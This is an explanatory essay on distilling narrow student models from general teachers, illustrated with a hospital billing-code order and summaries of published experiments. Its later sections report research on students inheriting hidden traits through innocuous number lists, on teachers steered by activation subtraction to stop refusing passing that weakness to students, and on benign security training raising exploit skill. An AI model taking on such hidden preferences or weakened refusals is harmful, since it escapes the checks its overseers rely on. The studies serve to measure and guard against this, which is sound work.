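In *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now generally available* (2025), AWS claims that distilled models are up to 500% faster and 75% cheaper than the originals, with less than 2% loss of accuracy "for use cases like RAG" (*retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a model answers from documents found by a search). AWS makes this claim without identifying the teacher, the student or the test, so a hospital group cannot tell how far it applies to billing codes. The speed and price figures are also best results,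 which may come from a pair of models that AWS no longer offers.

Even a 2% loss could matter. If the teacher codes 95 of every 100 letters correctly and the student codes 93, a clerk has to correct seven letters instead of five, an increase of 40%. Whether a 75% saving justifies this depends on the cost of a wrong code, and average accuracy doesn't show whether the extra mistakes fall on cheap admissions or expensive ones.

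OpenAI claimed in 2024 that students could match advanced models on specific tasks at much lower cost, but gave no figures for performance or cost. It charged its standard fine-tuning prices for training and running a student, beyond a free daily allowance offered until the end of October 2024. Google promises lower cost and shorter delays, also without figures, and recommends distillation mainly where the teacher does much better than the student on the customer's task. This is sensible because a student that already does the task as well as the teacher has little to gain.

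Together AI reports that Qwen3.8-27B used to reply in Thai when asked for Lao, but reached 93% of Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score after training on that model's translations. The company was testing its own product on a single language, and 93% of the score does not necessarily mean that 93% of the translations were as good.

### What customers may do with the outputs

AI developers commonly forbid customers from using a model's outputs to train models that compete with the developer's own. Some have allowed exceptions, such as fine-tuning on the developer's platform or training classifiers that the customer does not share.

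A distillation service is in effect an exception, and the provider keeps control by choosing which student models are available. OpenAI, Google and AWS all pair teachers with students from the same family, such as Gemini with Gemini or Nova with Nova. AWS also checks that any logged replies a customer uses for training came from the model the customer named as the teacher.

The ban on competing models would rarely affect a hospital group that wants billing codes for its own use. A company that sells billing-code software to hundreds of hospitals would face more risk, especially if the teacher model's developer sells something similar. The risk depends largely on what "compete" means in the contract. Enforcement is also a problem. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse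 several companies of breaching such terms by training on American models.

Providers also accept restrictions. AWS, for example, promises not to use a customer's data to train any other teacher or student model for public use. A hospital group would want the same promise from a company that keeps its teacher in-house, because the hospitals' discharge letters could otherwise be used to improve the company's general model or a competitor's billing software.

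If the company kept the teacher entirely in-house, customers would have none of its outputs to train on. The company's contract could still forbid them to train other models on the student's outputs or to retrain the student for another job. But the company could not see what the hospital group did with the weights on the group's own machines.

### Keeping the teacher internal

To keep the teacher internal, a provider would have to stop selling access to it. Customers would then lose the option of training on old replies, and they could not run the comparison between student and teacher that Google suggests. The provider could run that comparison itself and report the scores, but the customer would have to trust them. The hospital group can check the student more easily than most customers, because it can compare the student's output with codes from its own clerks. A customer that chose distillation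 because it had no correct answers of its own would have more difficulty checking the student.

The provider would also need to control the prompts. Google accepts up to 50,000 prompts in a training file and lets the customer request up to five answers to each, so one job can produce 250,000 teacher answers. In its instructions, Google asks for varied prompts and does not limit the file to one task. Even without direct access to the teacher, a customer could fill the file with questions about chemistry, law and programming, and rent a student trained on the teacher's answers to all of them. To prevent this, the provider would have to check that each file fits the task ordered, or write the prompts itself from the customer's specification.

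The choice of student would have to change too. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova Micro are general models before the extra training begins, and there is no reason to expect some thousands of discharge letters to erase everything else they can do. Google's sample request for trying out a finished student is "hi, say something", which is a general chat prompt rather than a narrow task such as billing coding. Together AI advertises that its Lao translator kept its Thai. This is good for most customers, who don't want a model to get worse at one job when it learns another. But a provider that relies on the student's limits for safety would have to begin with a less capable model, or remove abilities afterwards, and then test for what was left. Beginning with an untrained model would be expensive because it would have to learn English as well as billing, and Bedrock's 15,000 examples would not be enough.

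Someone would have to inspect the training data, as the LessWrong commenter proposed. If the hospital group's clerks did it, they would see some of the teacher model's output. A sample of 200 synthetic letters would reveal very little about a general model, but a provider with thousands of customers would need to track how many it had shown in total. If only the provider's staff inspected the data, none of it would leave the company, but the customer would have no independent check on letters written by a model it could not examine.

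Finally, the provider would have to decide whether to hand over the student's weights or keep hosting it. If it had the weights, the hospital group could keep patients' letters on its own computers and continue running the student after the provider retired the general model. It would still need the provider to retrain the student when the billing codes changed. Hosting is closer to the structured access that Shevlane recommends, since the provider could watch for odd requests and withdraw the student if it turned out to have retained too much of the general model's knowledge. But the hospital group would then have to send every letter to the provider, much as it would with the general model.

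## How well students perform the tasks they were trained for

How much of a teacher's performance its student keeps depends mostly on the task. Students nearly match their teachers at sorting text into a fixed set of categories. In mathematics and programming, they keep most of the teacher's score on easy problems but much less on hard ones. Their performance on long tasks that involve tools is harder to judge, because most comparisons between students and teachers use single questions.

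### Style and accuracy

Two papers from 2023 give very different impressions of what a student can learn. In the more optimistic one, *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh and colleagues train the student on the teacher's reasons for its answers. They claim in the subtitle that small models can outperform larger ones with less training data.

Gudibande and Wallace (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, were much less hopeful. They trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. The students copied ChatGPT's style well but not its factual accuracy, and human raters could miss the difference in accuracy. On tasks that the training data barely covered, the students closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT. Gudibande and Wallace concluded that closing the gap would take an unwieldy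 amount of data or a better model to start from.

This is bad news for anyone who wants to copy ChatGPT as a whole. It matters less for the billing-code order, because every training example covers the task the hospital group wants done. The group's clerks should still test the student by comparing its codes with a correct list they wrote beforehand, because if they only judge whether its output looks right, they may approve a fluent student that gets the codes wrong.

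### Classification and extraction

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, built students with a very narrow job. Each student reads a message that someone has sent to a chatbot and decides whether it belongs to any of seven harmful categories, such as self-harm or hate speech. The researchers wanted the students to run on an ordinary processor, without the graphics chips that larger models need. A hospital group that keeps its letters on its own computers might want the same.

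The teacher was Llama Guard 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that does the same job. It labelled about 97,000 messages in roughly eight hours. The researchers trained students of several sizes on these labels and tested them on 6,361 other messages, 600 of them harmless. The test labels did not come from the teacher, so a student could not score well just by repeating the teacher's mistakes.

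| Model | Parameters | Harmful messages caught | False alarms on harmless messages | Score for naming the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | 0.556 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 0.503 |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 0.500 |

The last column is an average *F1 score*. For each category, F1 combines the share of the model's flags that are correct with the share of real cases the model flags. A perfect model scores 1.

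The Qwen2.5 student was nearly as good as a teacher 16 times its size at deciding whether to block a message. It raised fewer false alarms, 23 against the teacher's 29, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be luck. The DistilBERT student caught more harmful messages than the teacher but raised twice as many false alarms. The teacher had a larger lead at naming the category than at deciding whether to block. Assigning billing codes is more like naming the category, and there are thousands of codes instead of seven categories, so the hospital group would probably see a larger drop in performance than these students showed at blocking.

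A model that only counts words and word fragments scored 0.529 for naming the category, higher than either student in the table. But it also raised false alarms on a quarter of the harmless messages, which a customer comparing models only by category score would miss.

Only about 1,300 of the training messages concerned self-harm, so the researchers gave rare categories extra weight in training. When they trained a very small student without the extra weight, its F1 score for self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196. A student trained on an ordinary mix of discharge letters might likewise do poorly on letters about rare operations. The company could give those letters extra weight or have the teacher write more of them.

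Students can also inherit the teacher's faults. da Cruz Filho and colleagues noticed that their teacher, Llama Guard, often missed personal information and sometimes called obviously harmful messages safe, and they corrected those labels before training. They warn that any blind spots they did not notice will pass to the students. They did not measure this directly, but they did measure one pattern that passed from teacher to student. Llama Guard almost never put a message in two categories, and did so for only 13 of the 25,997 harmful labels in the data for their main students. The Qwen2.5 student, which writes its answer as text, never gave two categories in the test, though students with a separate output for each category sometimes did.

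This habit could not lower the test score because each message had only one correct category. It would be a serious fault in billing, since many patients leave hospital with several conditions. If the teacher tended to stop after the main diagnosis, its student would probably do the same, and a test that checked only the main diagnosis would not reveal the problem.

Teachers can also help students that leave items out of lists. In the experiment where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote notes for Claude Haiku 4.5, Ozdayi and Wadhwa asked the models to match the columns of two tables. Without the notes, Haiku returned an average of 2.2 matches per problem, while the correct answers averaged 3.2. With the notes, it returned 3.2, and more of them were right. This closed 59% of the gap between its score and its teacher's, compared with 52% on spatial puzzles. The gap was largest in competition mathematics,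 where the notes made no difference, so a company cannot assume that a student will improve most on the tasks where it is furthest behind.

Thinking Machines Lab cites a 2025 paper by Vedula and colleagues as an example of effective distillation for extracting clinical information from medical notes, a task similar to reading discharge letters.

### Mathematics and code

Mathematics and programming are convenient for measuring students because a computer can check the answers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and six students that learned from it. The researchers used R1 to produce 800,000 examples, then trained open Qwen and Llama models on them as ordinary text. They did no reinforcement learning on the students, although they expected it to improve them substantially.

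They also wanted to know whether a small model could do as well by practising alone. They took a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and trained it by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, rewarding correct answers. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved, usually on a single attempt:

| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Easier maths (MATH-500) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
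|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32B model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The 32B student scored 87% to 97% as high as its teacher with about a twentieth of the parameters. It also beat the 32B model trained with extensive reinforcement learning instead of R1's worked examples on all four tests, and its lead in competition mathematics was more than 25 points. DeepSeek's researchers add that surpassing human ability may still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

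The small students lost far more on hard problems. The 1.5B student kept 86% of R1's score on the easier mathematics but only 26% on programming. Even on the easier mathematics, R1 got about 3 problems in 100 wrong and the student got 16 wrong.

In competition mathematics, the 1.5B student also outscored two leading general models of 2024, GPT-4o (9.3% of problems solved) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0%). It scored well below both models in science and programming. All of these models are old now, but the result is still useful evidence for the proposal because it shows that a very small student can beat much larger general models at one type of task without matching them at others.

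A customer can recover some of the lost accuracy by running the student many times and taking its most common answer. With 64 attempts at each competition problem, the 7B student's score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, slightly above what R1 achieved in one attempt. The hospital group could do this with difficult letters, at 64 times the running cost. The method corrects mistakes that vary between attempts, but it would not help if the student had learned a wrong billing rule and applied it every time.

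Scoring the student's own attempts can improve it further. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from the developers of Qwen3, who started with a student that had already learned from teacher-written text:

| Training | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Computing time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
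| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation on about 77,000 problems to raise its 8B student from 60% to 70% on the same mathematics test. It had estimated that training on teacher-written text would take about 2 million problems. On-policy distillation used 9 to 30 times less computation, depending on whether the comparison included the computation the teacher needed to write the text.

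Other students gained much less. The 7B student that Lee and colleagues trained closed only about a third of the gap with its 32B teacher, even with their improved method. The share varied widely between tests. On MATH-500, the student rose from 87.2% to 91.2%, against the teacher's 94.0%, closing more than half the gap. On Minerva, it rose from 41.9% to 44.5%, against 62.9%, closing about an eighth. Reinforcement learning gave no overall improvement. The student may have gained little from its teacher because it had already seen most of what the teacher could offer. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies a teacher that offers something new as an important condition.

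It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the teacher. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* argues that the gains come largely from making the student less likely to write improbable tokens. Its method does this without a teacher, and raised a 1.7B model's score on AIME 2024 by 35 points, 17 more than on-policy distillation did. If this holds for other tasks, some students could improve considerably with less access to the teacher. But suppressing improbable tokens can only bring out abilities the student already has, so it could not teach the student a billing rule it had never seen.

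### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

A company's best model may not be its best teacher, because a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student, an effect researchers call the *capacity gap*. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the size of the student determines the best size for the teacher. Each student in its experiments was a cut-down version of its teacher, trained on that teacher's outputs, and the experiments compared teacher sizes to find which worked best.

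Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the problem on a larger scale. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They wanted to predict the student's *loss*, its cross-entropy on text it had not seen, where lower is better. The formula that they fitted is:

> L_S = L_T + M · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ
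>
> M = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁ · f₁)

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by training on the same amount of ordinary text without a teacher. The remaining letters are positive constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%.

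A better teacher lowers L_T, which helps the student, but it also raises M, because its probabilities are harder for the student to imitate. As an invented example, suppose L_T falls from 2.6 to 2.4 and M rises from 0.20 to 0.25. The student's loss then improves from 2.80 to 2.65. If an even better teacher lowers L_T to 2.2 but raises M to 0.50, the student's loss goes back up to 2.70, so the company would have done better to use the teacher with a loss of 2.4.

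Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size matters only because it affects the teacher's loss. The capacity gap is a difference in how well the two models learn, so a rule based on size alone covers only a special case. Song and Zheng point out that training the student for longer can change which teacher is best. They also note that the formula describes training on a fixed set of text, whereas in on-policy distillation the text changes as the student improves. Still, Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar result when its 8B student learned slightly better from another 8B model than from a 32B one.

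This mildly favors the proposal. The best teacher for billing codes might be an older or smaller in-house model. If so, the company could fill routine orders without using its most capable model. It would have to try several teachers to find out, because a formula fitted to general web text cannot be used to pick the best one for discharge letters.

The same experiments show that, given enough data and computing power, a model trained on ordinary text does at least as well as a student of the same size. Distillation is more efficient when the training budget is limited and the teacher already exists or has other uses. A company that wants only one small model and would have to build a teacher first would do better to train the small model directly. Distillation suits a company that already has a general model and expects thousands of orders for narrow ones. But a hospital group with ten years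 of letters that its clerks have already coded might not need a teacher, because it could train a small model on those letters.

### Tasks that resist narrowing

Suppose the hospital group also wants a model that contests rejected insurance claims. The model would have to find the patient's record, read the insurer's rules, identify a missing test result, request it from the ward, write an appeal and deal with the reply. This is still one job, but it would be much harder to turn into a list of training examples.

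This task requires broad knowledge, because a claim may depend on anything from kidney disease to contract law. DeepSeek's small students did badly on graduate-level science. The 1.5B student scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A student can get this knowledge only from the model it starts as or from a great deal of extra training. Either makes the student larger or more general, and so less like the product the proposal calls for.

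The job also requires planning over many steps, so a small loss of accuracy on each step becomes a large one over the whole job. A teacher that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time, while a student that gets each step right 97% of the time will do so only 22% of the time. These figures are too pessimistic for a model that can notice an error and go back, because they assume that mistakes are independent and that any mistake ruins the job.

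Recovering from errors and surprises is especially valuable on long tasks. A hospital ward might send the wrong patient's results, or an insurer might have changed its form. This skill is difficult to teach from teacher-written examples because they contain only the surprises that the teacher happened to meet. On-policy distillation should help, but a 2026 paper, *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found that the token-by-token scoring Thinking Machines Lab had described is brittle on long tasks.

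Few published tests measure how well students do long tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports how well the teacher repairs faults in real software projects, but its comparison of the students covers only shorter problems. Ozdayi and Wadhwa used tasks that take a single reply, and they list longer tasks as a gap in their work. A company that promised a claims-contesting student today would therefore have little published evidence that it would work, although this gap doesn't show that students cannot do long tasks.

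### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, told Semafor that companies relying on distillation are taking a shortcut that often leads to a dead end. "You've basically stuffed your model full of somebody else's knowledge," he said. According to Semafor's reporter, the argument is that the large developers do not publish their training data, so a company that copies their models' outputs cannot know what those developers prioritised. On this argument, the company's model may do well on specific tasks but will eventually fall behind across a wide range of them. Suleyman has a commercial interest in making this case, since Microsoft is building its own models with what he calls "zero distillation".

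The measurements partly support the view that training students this way is a dead end. Gudibande and Wallace's students lagged behind their teacher on tasks outside their training data, and DeepSeek's smaller students did much worse than theirs on hard problems. But DeepSeek's 32B student stayed within ten points of its teacher on all four tests. Those tests all measured reasoning, so they provide little evidence about performance on other kinds of work.

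Developers of leading models also use distillation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trains its flagship, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with guidance from more than ten specialised teachers. In these cases distillation is one stage of a longer process, and the student learns from teachers that the developer built for the purpose. NVIDIA's example does not refute Suleyman, because he criticises companies that depend on someone else's model.

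The weakness in his objection is close to an advantage for a company that sells only narrow students, because the company wants its billing model to fall behind at everything except billing. The objection would count against this approach only if distilled models also fell behind on the task they were trained for, and according to Semafor's article, distillation can work well there.

### Orders that a company could fill today

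A *model factory*, an in-house process that turns task orders into tested students, could probably fill the billing-code order for common admissions, because the task has a fixed set of answers, the teacher can produce plenty of examples, and clerks can check the results. The same is true of sorting customer complaints, extracting dates and amounts from invoices, or screening messages for a chatbot. The teacher must already be good at the task, however. In the safety experiment, the teacher and all the students were poor at recognising harmful advice, which da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute to how the category was defined rather than to the size of the models. Similarly, if the hospital group's billing rules are ambiguous, training a better student will not resolve the ambiguity.

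Rare and expensive codes should still go to a clerk. The student could also pass on any letter it is unsure about, but this would not catch every mistake. When the safety models misjudged a harmful message, they usually raised no flag. A billing student might likewise leave out a code without showing doubt, so clerks would need to check a sample of the letters it handled alone.

The factory also has to test the exact file it delivers. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues compressed their Qwen2.5 student to run faster on ordinary computers, its score for naming the category dropped from 0.503 to 0.467. The factory would need to test again whenever the billing codes changed, because Thinking Machines Lab warns that training a model on new material can damage behaviour it learned earlier.

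The factory could fill orders for mathematics or programming if the problems are short, a computer can check the answers, and the customer accepts a fairly large student. A 32B model would suit many of these orders, but releasing it would give the customer a much more capable model than a 66-million-parameter classifier. The factory could not responsibly accept orders for contesting insurance claims, running a research project, or managing a hospital's computer systems. It could offer students for parts of those jobs, such as finding the insurer's reason for rejecting a claim, and leave the planning to the hospital's staff.

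## What students learn beyond the assigned task

A student that assigns billing codes accurately may have learned other things from its teacher. These could include *knowledge*, such as which drugs doctors prescribe together, and *dispositions* (habits and preferences), such as how readily a model refuses a harmful request. The student may also have improved at *neighbouring skills*, meaning tasks that draw on the same abilities as the assigned one. For example, a model that knows which codes insurers pay most for could be good at padding a bill. A test of billing accuracy would not reveal any of this. Whichever teacher the company chooses, the student also has what it learned in *pretraining*, the general training it had before the company began training it for this task.

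### Knowledge of things the student never saw

The clearest demonstration comes from Hinton and colleagues, who trained a student on a large network's soft labels for handwritten digits, leaving out all the images of a 3. The student made 206 errors on the 10,000 test images, including 133 on the 1,010 images of a 3, so it recognised about 87% of the 3s before anyone adjusted it.

Most of the errors came from the network's *bias* for 3, a constant it adds to that digit's logit whatever the image looks like. No training image was a 3, so training had pushed this bias much too low. When Hinton and colleagues raised it by 3.5, the student's errors fell to 109, with only 14 on 3s, which is the 98.6% success rate mentioned earlier. Errors on the other nine digits rose from 73 to 95.

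Soft labels made this possible because the student had an output for "3" and the teacher supplied a probability for it with every image. An 8 with a faint left side looks somewhat like a 3, so the teacher gives "3" a higher probability for that image than for a plain 1. Over tens of thousands of images, the student can learn which curves and gaps make a 3 more likely, and a real 3 has most of them at once. Hard labels would have given "3" a probability of zero every time, so the student would have learned only that the answer is never 3.

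The student trained only on 7s and 8s had a similar problem. It got 47.3% of the test images wrong at first. The researchers then lowered its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6, which cut its error rate to 13.2%. Anyone who tested the student before that change would have greatly underestimated it, and anyone who has a model's weights can make such a change.

These results slightly overstate how well the method works, because Hinton and colleagues chose each correction to give the best score on the test images. Digits also have a lot in common, so the effect may be weaker in other subjects. A student trained on heart patients might well learn some kidney codes, since the same people often have both kinds of illness, but the soft labels for those patients seem less likely to teach it much about eye surgery. Learning an extra kidney code does no harm. The effect would matter more for a student that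 sorts industrial chemicals for shipping, if the teacher's small probabilities also taught it which of them resemble nerve agents.

Soft labels can pass on more general abilities too. The teacher in these experiments had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels in any direction, so it had learned to ignore small shifts. The student trained on unshifted images, but Hinton and colleagues concluded that it acquired some of this tolerance from the soft labels.

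A student could learn particular facts from the teacher as well as general patterns. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word. If the teacher had trained on real discharge letters, a "made-up" letter might closely copy one of them, and a student trained on it might repeat the details. Removing the patient's name would do little to hide their identity if the letter still described a rare illness, a small town and a date. The company can search teacher-written letters for long passages that also appear in the teacher's training data, if it has kept that data, but it cannot search soft labels this way. Keeping a customer's letters out of the teacher's training altogether is probably safest, which gives the hospital group another reason to ask for the kind of promise that AWS makes.

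### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher can pass a trait to a student through data that has no visible connection with the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models, largely following the original design:

1. They give the teacher an instruction saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
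2. They throw away every continuation that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and collect 10,000 that pass.
3. They train the student on these lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal and similar things, using 50 different prompts 100 times each, and count the answers that mention cats. They compare the result with the same model before training.

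The student model sometimes favours cats, and may answer with a pun about purring. Filtering by content cannot prevent this, because by the third step the lists contain only numbers, with nothing about cats to remove.

The trait seems to depend on a small part of the data. Nief and colleagues cite a study by Schrodi and colleagues, who looked for places where the cat-loving teacher wrote a different digit than it otherwise would have. When they left those digits out of the training, the effect disappeared. So a filter can work, but this one requires an ordinary version of the teacher for comparison, which a company doesn't have if it is worried about a trait it hasn't identified.

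Whether the teacher and student start as the same model also seems to matter. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues' results suggest the transfer may fail between fundamentally different base models. Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about the shared starting point.

Suppose the teacher and student have identical weights, and someone gives the teacher a trait by changing its weights by a small amount d, which is a list with one number for each weight. For some input, let J be the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs for this input then shift by about Jd. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first small step changes its weights in proportion to JᵀJd, where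 Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this step by d, number by number, and adding up the results shows whether the student is moving the same way as the teacher did:

> d · (JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The answer is a square, so it cannot be negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher moves the student partly in the direction of the teacher's change, or at worst at right angles to it. Even training on lists of numbers can move the student in that direction, as long as the change affects the numbers the teacher writes. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different table, so the expression is no longer a square and the student may move either with the teacher's change or against it.

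The calculation gives only the direction of a very small step, so the effect could still be too weak to notice. It also doesn't quite fit the animal experiments, where an instruction gives the teacher its preference and the teacher's weights don't change.

In practice the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's *rank* limits how complicated a change it can make. A preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect was weak or absent when the rank was very low or very high, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the student's weights. They found it in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

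It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instruction that comes before a user's question. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. One student trained on lists that followed a prompt beginning "You are ChatGPT". When the researchers tested it with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, but with Qwen's usual prompt it did so in only 0.9%. A company that tested this student only with Qwen's prompt would have found no sign of the preference.

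The paper's title may make the problem sound easier to avoid than it is. LoRA is popular because it is cheap, so a company training thousands of narrow models has an obvious reason to use it. Cloud and colleagues also found strong and consistent effects when they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those results also depend on LoRA.

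### How much of a teacher's weakness passes to the student

König and colleagues measured how much of a teacher model's readiness to answer harmful requests passed to its student. Unlike a fondness for wolves, this trait might worry a hospital group.

The researchers made the teacher less likely to refuse by altering its internal activity. They ran 148 harmful and 165 harmless prompts through the model and recorded the average difference in activity between the two sets. They then subtracted a multiple of this difference from the teacher's activity while it wrote its answers. A larger multiple made the teacher refuse less. The altered teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained students based on the same model on those answers. They trained a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

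The researchers put 100 harmful requests to each model and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies. If T and S are the percentages of unsafe replies from the teacher and the student, the *transfer ratio* is:

> τ = (S with interference − S without) / (T with interference − T without)

A ratio of 0 means that the student acquired none of the teacher's new weakness, and 1 means that it acquired all of it.

| Strength of interference | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | τ for Llama-2 | τ for Qwen2.5 |
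|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher was answering nearly every harmful request, then suddenly got worse, while the Qwen student got worse steadily. With the strongest interference, the Qwen student gave unsafe replies to 60 out of 100 requests, even though it had been trained only on answers to harmless questions. The small negative ratio is noise.

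The transfer may not have been entirely hidden, though. The training data consisted of ordinary prose, and a teacher that has stopped refusing might write in a noticeably more compliant tone even about harmless subjects. It is also uncertain whether the student picked up the change in refusal itself. König and colleagues did not subtract a random pattern of the same size for comparison, so any disturbance to the teacher might have produced text that weakened the student's refusals. With the strongest interference, 19% of the Llama teacher's replies to the harmful requests were garbled. The experiments cover two 7-billion-parameter models, and all the students used a form of LoRA at rank 16, a choice that Nief and colleagues' results suggest could make a large difference.

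In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) tested whether students pick up censorship from a real teacher, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Across 76 matched pairs of prompts, the teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher on politically sensitive questions about China than on comparable questions. The students started from an American base model and were trained on the teacher's outputs to learn financial reasoning. They improved at finance and were no more censored than the base model.

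We would expect this if hidden traits pass only between models that share a starting model. But the censorship may have had little chance to show in answers about finance. The researchers work for CTGT, a company that sells AI for finance, so they have an interest in finding that such students are safe. They add that a student trained on its own outputs scored the same as the one with the Chinese teacher, so that teacher may not have taught its student much of anything.

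### Benign security work and offensive skill

A student model can learn skills closely related to its assigned task without any hidden signal in the training data. Suppose a bank orders a model that finds and repairs faults in its software. To repair a fault, the model has to find it and understand what an attacker could do with it, which is most of what an attacker needs to know. The student can therefore become better at attacking software even if its training data contains no attacks.

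OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an in-house study of this problem. The details here come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI gave programming and defensive security tasks to a teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship in September. Two students started from the same model. One trained on the teacher's work with only the reasoning summaries customers can see, and the other trained on the work with the full reasoning. OpenAI then gave both students a small amount of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

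OpenAI tested the students on two sets of cybersecurity problems. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting known weaknesses in software such as browsers. The table gives their scores when they could use the most tokens, about 520,000 by OpenAI's weighted count:

| Training data | ExploitBench before reinforcement learning | ExploitBench after | SEC-bench Pro before | SEC-bench Pro after |
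|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of reasoning | 13.9% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 30.6% |
| Full reasoning | 20.3% | 36.0% | 13.3% | 38.4% |

The student trained on the full reasoning did better in every column. Since both students learned from the same kinds of harmless work, the result supports OpenAI's view that students learn skills from the full reasoning that apply beyond the original tasks.

After reinforcement learning, the order reversed on ExploitBench when responses were limited to about 16,000 tokens. The student trained with summaries scored 18.0%, and the one trained with full reasoning scored 13.6%. Perhaps the second student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that full reasoning kept its advantage at higher budgets after reinforcement learning.

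The table also shows that a little reinforcement learning raised the score of the student with summaries from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro. That student then scored higher on both tests than the student with full reasoning had before reinforcement learning. So a company that withheld the reasoning and measured a harmless 1.5% could not assume that the score would stay there once the bank had the weights and could train the model further.

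OpenAI has a commercial reason to emphasise the value of its hidden reasoning, and it plans to repeat the study with other students and training procedures. Even so, the result is awkward for a company that keeps its general model in-house and releases only narrow ones. Full access to the teacher's reasoning is one of the main advantages such a company has over an outsider, but in this study that access also gave the student more of the neighbouring skill.

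### Refusals that do not cross

A capable general model has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests. The neighbouring skills a student model picks up would be less of a worry if it learned these refusals too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to transfer refusals in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, but made their student models less safe.

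The teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which is good at refusing harmful requests. The researchers sent it about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three students on the text of its replies, which amounts to using hard labels. They then tested each student on 3,150 other prompts, again in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave the students school-level mathematics problems to see whether the training had affected anything else.

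| Model | Unsafe replies before | Unsafe replies after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
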